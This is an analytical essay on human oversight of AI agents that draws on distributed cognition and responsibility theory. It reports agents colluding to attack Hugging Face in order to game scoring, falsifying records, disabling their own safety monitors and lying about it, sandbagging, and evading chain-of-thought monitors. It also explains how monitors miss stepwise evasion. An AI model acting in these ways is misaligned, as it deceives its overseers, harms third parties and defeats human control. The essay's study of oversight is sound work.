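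Suppose one bearing taker on the bridge cares only about looking accurate. They could wait until the plotter has drawn the other two lines, then report the bearing that passes through the point where those lines cross. The triangle would vanish, and the plotter would trust the position more than usual, although it rests on only two real sightings.

### Agents with goals of their own

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from another safety organisation to OpenAI's offices for six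 days.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They also went to great lengths to get around one check that OpenAI wasn't running.

In their written reasoning, the agents described the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks. They joined anyway, apparently because they expected the results to be useful to other agents and were generally inclined to help their "peers". When the attack began, 533 agents had been exchanging messages for at least four hours, and over 90% of them took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

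The agents worked together impressively. They claimed jobs, asked each other to hold off, and vetoed plans. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent set one up because the shared message board had become too crowded, apparently without copying the first, and this time the idea spread. The navigation team in the harbour had found its new division of labour in much the same way. Distributed cognition can describe the group of agents as well as it describes a crew, but nothing in the theory distinguishes a group that serves its overseers from one that doesn't.

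Two later incidents at OpenAI were smaller and more ambiguous. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents in both incidents considered whether to preserve the safety monitoring, then treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

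When an agent gets around its monitor, the right remedy depends on the cause. An agent that is too eager to finish a job may behave better with clearer instructions, whereas one that tends to evade monitoring may look for another way to do so. A designer who can't tell which it is should put the monitor where the agent can't change it, since that helps in both cases.

Defenders of the older theories can fairly point out that people have conflicting goals too. Banks require two signatures on large payments because they don't assume that every employee is honest, and an analyst can trace information through a bank as easily as through a cockpit. So analysts should ask whether each check would still work if the agent knew about it, which Hutchins rarely had reason to ask.

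Another reply is that developers should make agents share people's goals. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) distinguishes goal alignment, in which an AI tries to do what someone asks, from value alignment, in which it holds to broad principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but ignored the spirit of other values they had learned in training. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of when such values will carry over to new situations.

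The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst ones. These investigations would cover some of what distributed cognition leaves out.

### Representations that nobody can watch

Hutchins could watch information move around a cockpit, but most of a language model's representations are patterns of activity inside a large network, and people can't read them directly. They can usually read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working towards an answer.

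Written reasoning can be good evidence. METR relied heavily on it to work out why agents had joined the attack, which a list of their actions would not have shown. Pachocki explains that it may be candid if developers reward a model only for its results, because training then gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning.

That protection is imperfect. OpenAI has reported accidentally grading the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear reduction in how informative the reasoning was, but expects that enough of this grading would make it less informative.

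Pachocki gives other reasons why written reasoning is becoming less useful:

- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning process.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports mixed results. Astra respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. The Stack, quoting OpenAI's fuller report, writes that Astra more often produced "empty or nearly empty" reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

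This makes lower counts of flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. As a hypothetical example, if each model misbehaved 100 times and a monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, because Astra writes less down, the flags would halve without any improvement in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so missed cases probably don't explain the whole difference. But a count of flags is of little use without an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses.

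Interpretability researchers try to examine a network's internal computation directly. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which is a plausible way to add the numbers but not the way the model had added them.

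Overseeing an agent that works for hours requires much more than tracing a short sum. The Anthropic researchers said their methods gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience, which has explained many small mechanisms without fully describing what a brain does. He sees promise in training monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity, but people would then have to trust the monitors' interpretation of it.

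Hutchins could not observe pilots' thoughts either, but he learned a great deal from what passed between people and instruments. An overseer can similarly study an agent's commands, files and messages. This works best when the agent depends on what the overseer can see. A speed marker is good evidence of the speed a crew will use because the crew flies by it. Likewise, a model's written reasoning is good evidence of how it did a task if the task was too hard to do without that reasoning, but weaker evidence if the model could have managed anyway. This fits OpenAI's finding that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

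Records of an agent's actions can mislead as well. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some falsified records. All the cases it found involved small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the falsification was aimed at the automatic scorer, not people. Still, a hospital's log of AI results is a useful check partly because the AI has no access to it.

### Too much to read

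Shneiderman's two axes fall short when an agent acts faster than a person can check. People who investigate afterwards face the same problem, even though they have no deadline for each action.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, they would total about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read at 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year. The investigators had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credit from OpenAI.

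These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were themselves hard to check. One missed a lot of data when it made a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. They often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, so METR worries that its account may be too charitable. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have detected them.

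Companies use a similar arrangement for everyday monitoring. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads each coding session after it ends and passes suspicious cases to people. A lot can happen before anyone looks. During the July attack, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

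A monitor also has to look at more than one action at a time. OpenAI describes a model that got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused its internal use of the model and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. This covers more of the work, as Hutchins would have recommended, but it gives the monitor far more to read, so a person is even less able to do the job alone.

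"Human control" then covers several quite different things:

| What the person does | What they control | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | Each action, in principle | Their own attention and knowledge |
| Sets limits in advance | The kinds of action the agent can take | Having foreseen what could go wrong |
| Reviews cases that an AI monitor selects | The response to those cases | The monitor's selection |
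| Investigates afterwards with AI help | The rules and models used next time | Complete records and accurate summaries |

In the third row, an AI has already selected what people will make decisions about, even though a company can truthfully say that people make the final decision in every row.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so it advises developers to still require human approval for actions with serious consequences. It also warns that because the monitor runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. The advice therefore partly relies on approval requests again, which can cause approval fatigue, although people will probably pay more attention to rare, important requests than to a fiftieth harmless one.

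There is still a reasonable case for delegating work to AI. METR says its investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI. A ship's captain also leaves the bearings to the crew without losing control of the ship. But the captain can take a bearing to check the crew's work, and can understand the chart in a few seconds. METR's researchers tried to check their agents' work but found many excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context.

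Delegating to an AI monitor is therefore safer if people can test the monitor without relying on it. They could plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many it reports, or read a random sample of sessions it passed as harmless. A monitor built on a different model may also help, though Shi and colleagues found that two models' mistakes were more alike than a model's and a person's. People can use these tests to learn how much control they have given up, but not to regain control over each action.

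### Who takes the blame?

If a cockpit's pilots and instruments share the job of remembering the plane's speeds, it's not obvious who is at fault when a speed is forgotten. Spreading a task across people and tools can make everyone's contribution look too small to matter, but in practice one person often gets the blame.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this person to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the system did.

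One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Norman would have called this a gulf of evaluation. Many early accounts blamed operator error, and the operators did make the wrong decision.

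In a more recent case, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at a phone and was not blameless. But US accident investigators also criticised the company for doing too little to supervise its drivers or to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

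Elish's cases show how blame can fall on operators, but they don't establish how often it does, partly because accidents that led to an argument about blame are the most likely to interest a researcher. The pattern is plausible for AI oversight because the law and the system's design can both easily shift blame onto the operator. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency" to prevent harm.

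If a programmer approves a command that deletes a customer's data, the company's records will show the programmer's name, the time and the click. But in Anthropic's experiment, about 86% of testers failed to refuse a planted dangerous command. Punishing the programmer won't do much to prevent a repeat if most people in the same position would have made the same mistake.

Distributed cognition can help here, although its vocabulary can also obscure responsibility. Tracing the command from the agent to the screen to the click shows who could have known about the danger and when they could have stopped it. Who should answer for the harm is a separate moral and legal question. An organisation has to settle it, preferably in advance, by naming someone for each duty and giving them the information, time and authority to carry it out. This is more important when oversight is layered, because each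 extra layer gives people another chance to pass the problem on.

An investigation's findings also depend on who defines its scope. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the company's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Investigators working on these terms can learn a lot about agents' behaviour, but they can't determine how much of the fault was the company's.

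### People who never use the system

User testing asks only users what they need, so it would have left out Elaine Herzberg, who was not a user of the test car that killed her, and Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it.

This neglect can make a bad design look good. Suppose a coding agent's shortcut saves a programmer ten minutes but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the passwords of 20,000 customers, each of whom would then spend an hour changing passwords. On average, each use of the shortcut would take up 20 hours of customers' time. A usability test would record the ten minutes saved but probably never the leak, because it would happen only about once in a thousand trials and the customers wouldn't be taking part in the test.

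The approval request has the same flaw, because it asks the programmer to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. Even a rested and attentive programmer might approve the shortcut, so better attention wouldn't be enough.

Supporters of human-centred design can say they have already dealt with this. ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" partly to include other stakeholders, Xu's principles cover affected people, and Scandinavian participatory design gave workers a say in systems before managers bought them. Designers could invite job applicants to help test recruitment software, and would probably learn something that recruiters wouldn't tell them.

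It's harder to do this for a general-purpose agent, because nobody knows in advance whom it will affect. Before July, OpenAI would have had no particular reason to consult Hugging Face about an internal test. People who can't be identified in advance need limits on what agents can reach, a way to report harm, and regulators or courts that can make the company pay for it. A design method can recommend these protections but can't enforce them, since they are mostly matters of law and power. A company that consults affected people is also still free to ignore them, as Gould's team was free to ignore its athletes.

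### How much control should people keep?

In November 2026, some of the AI industry's leaders argued in public about how much control people should keep over AI.

Mills (2026) reported the dispute for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios described a disagreement about whether superintelligent AI should one day make some decisions in people's place, and said that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could do so. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI against losing "agency and control".

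Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his own earlier remarks on this. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

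These executives all work for companies that compete for customers and public trust, so their statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do. Their positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since none of them publicly defended handing government to AI.

Amodei distinguished between AI governing and AI doing tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which appears to reproduce Axios's follow-up article, quotes him as saying that more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

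There is a good argument for his distinction. If an AI drives more safely than people, a rule that a person must be able to overrule it at any moment could lead to more deaths. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse on average. Insisting on human control of every task would therefore sometimes harm the people it is meant to serve.

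But a task can also be an act of government. An office that decides who gets a benefit payment is doing routine work, but it is also exercising state power over the person whose payment stops. Writing software is a task too, yet Anthropic says, according to The Straits Times, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and speeds up the development of the next model. People could approve each stage of such work and still lose much of their influence over where it leads.

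The underlying disagreement is about why human control is valuable. If it is valuable because people catch errors, it should shrink as AI becomes more reliable, as Licklider half expected in 1960. If it is valuable because people have a right to govern themselves, it shouldn't shrink just because a machine would govern better. Amodei's remark about legitimacy relies on the second reason, and his examples of cars and drugs rely on the first. The two reasons are compatible, but someone has to decide which applies to a particular decision. Whichever applies, there is also a practical reason for caution, because people can't yet verify what capable models will do in new situations. Pachocki believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

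The British government took a firmer position on 30 November, when Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

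An inspector could verify disclosure and independent checks, but "control" is much harder to verify until governments say which decisions it covers and what a person must be able to do about them.
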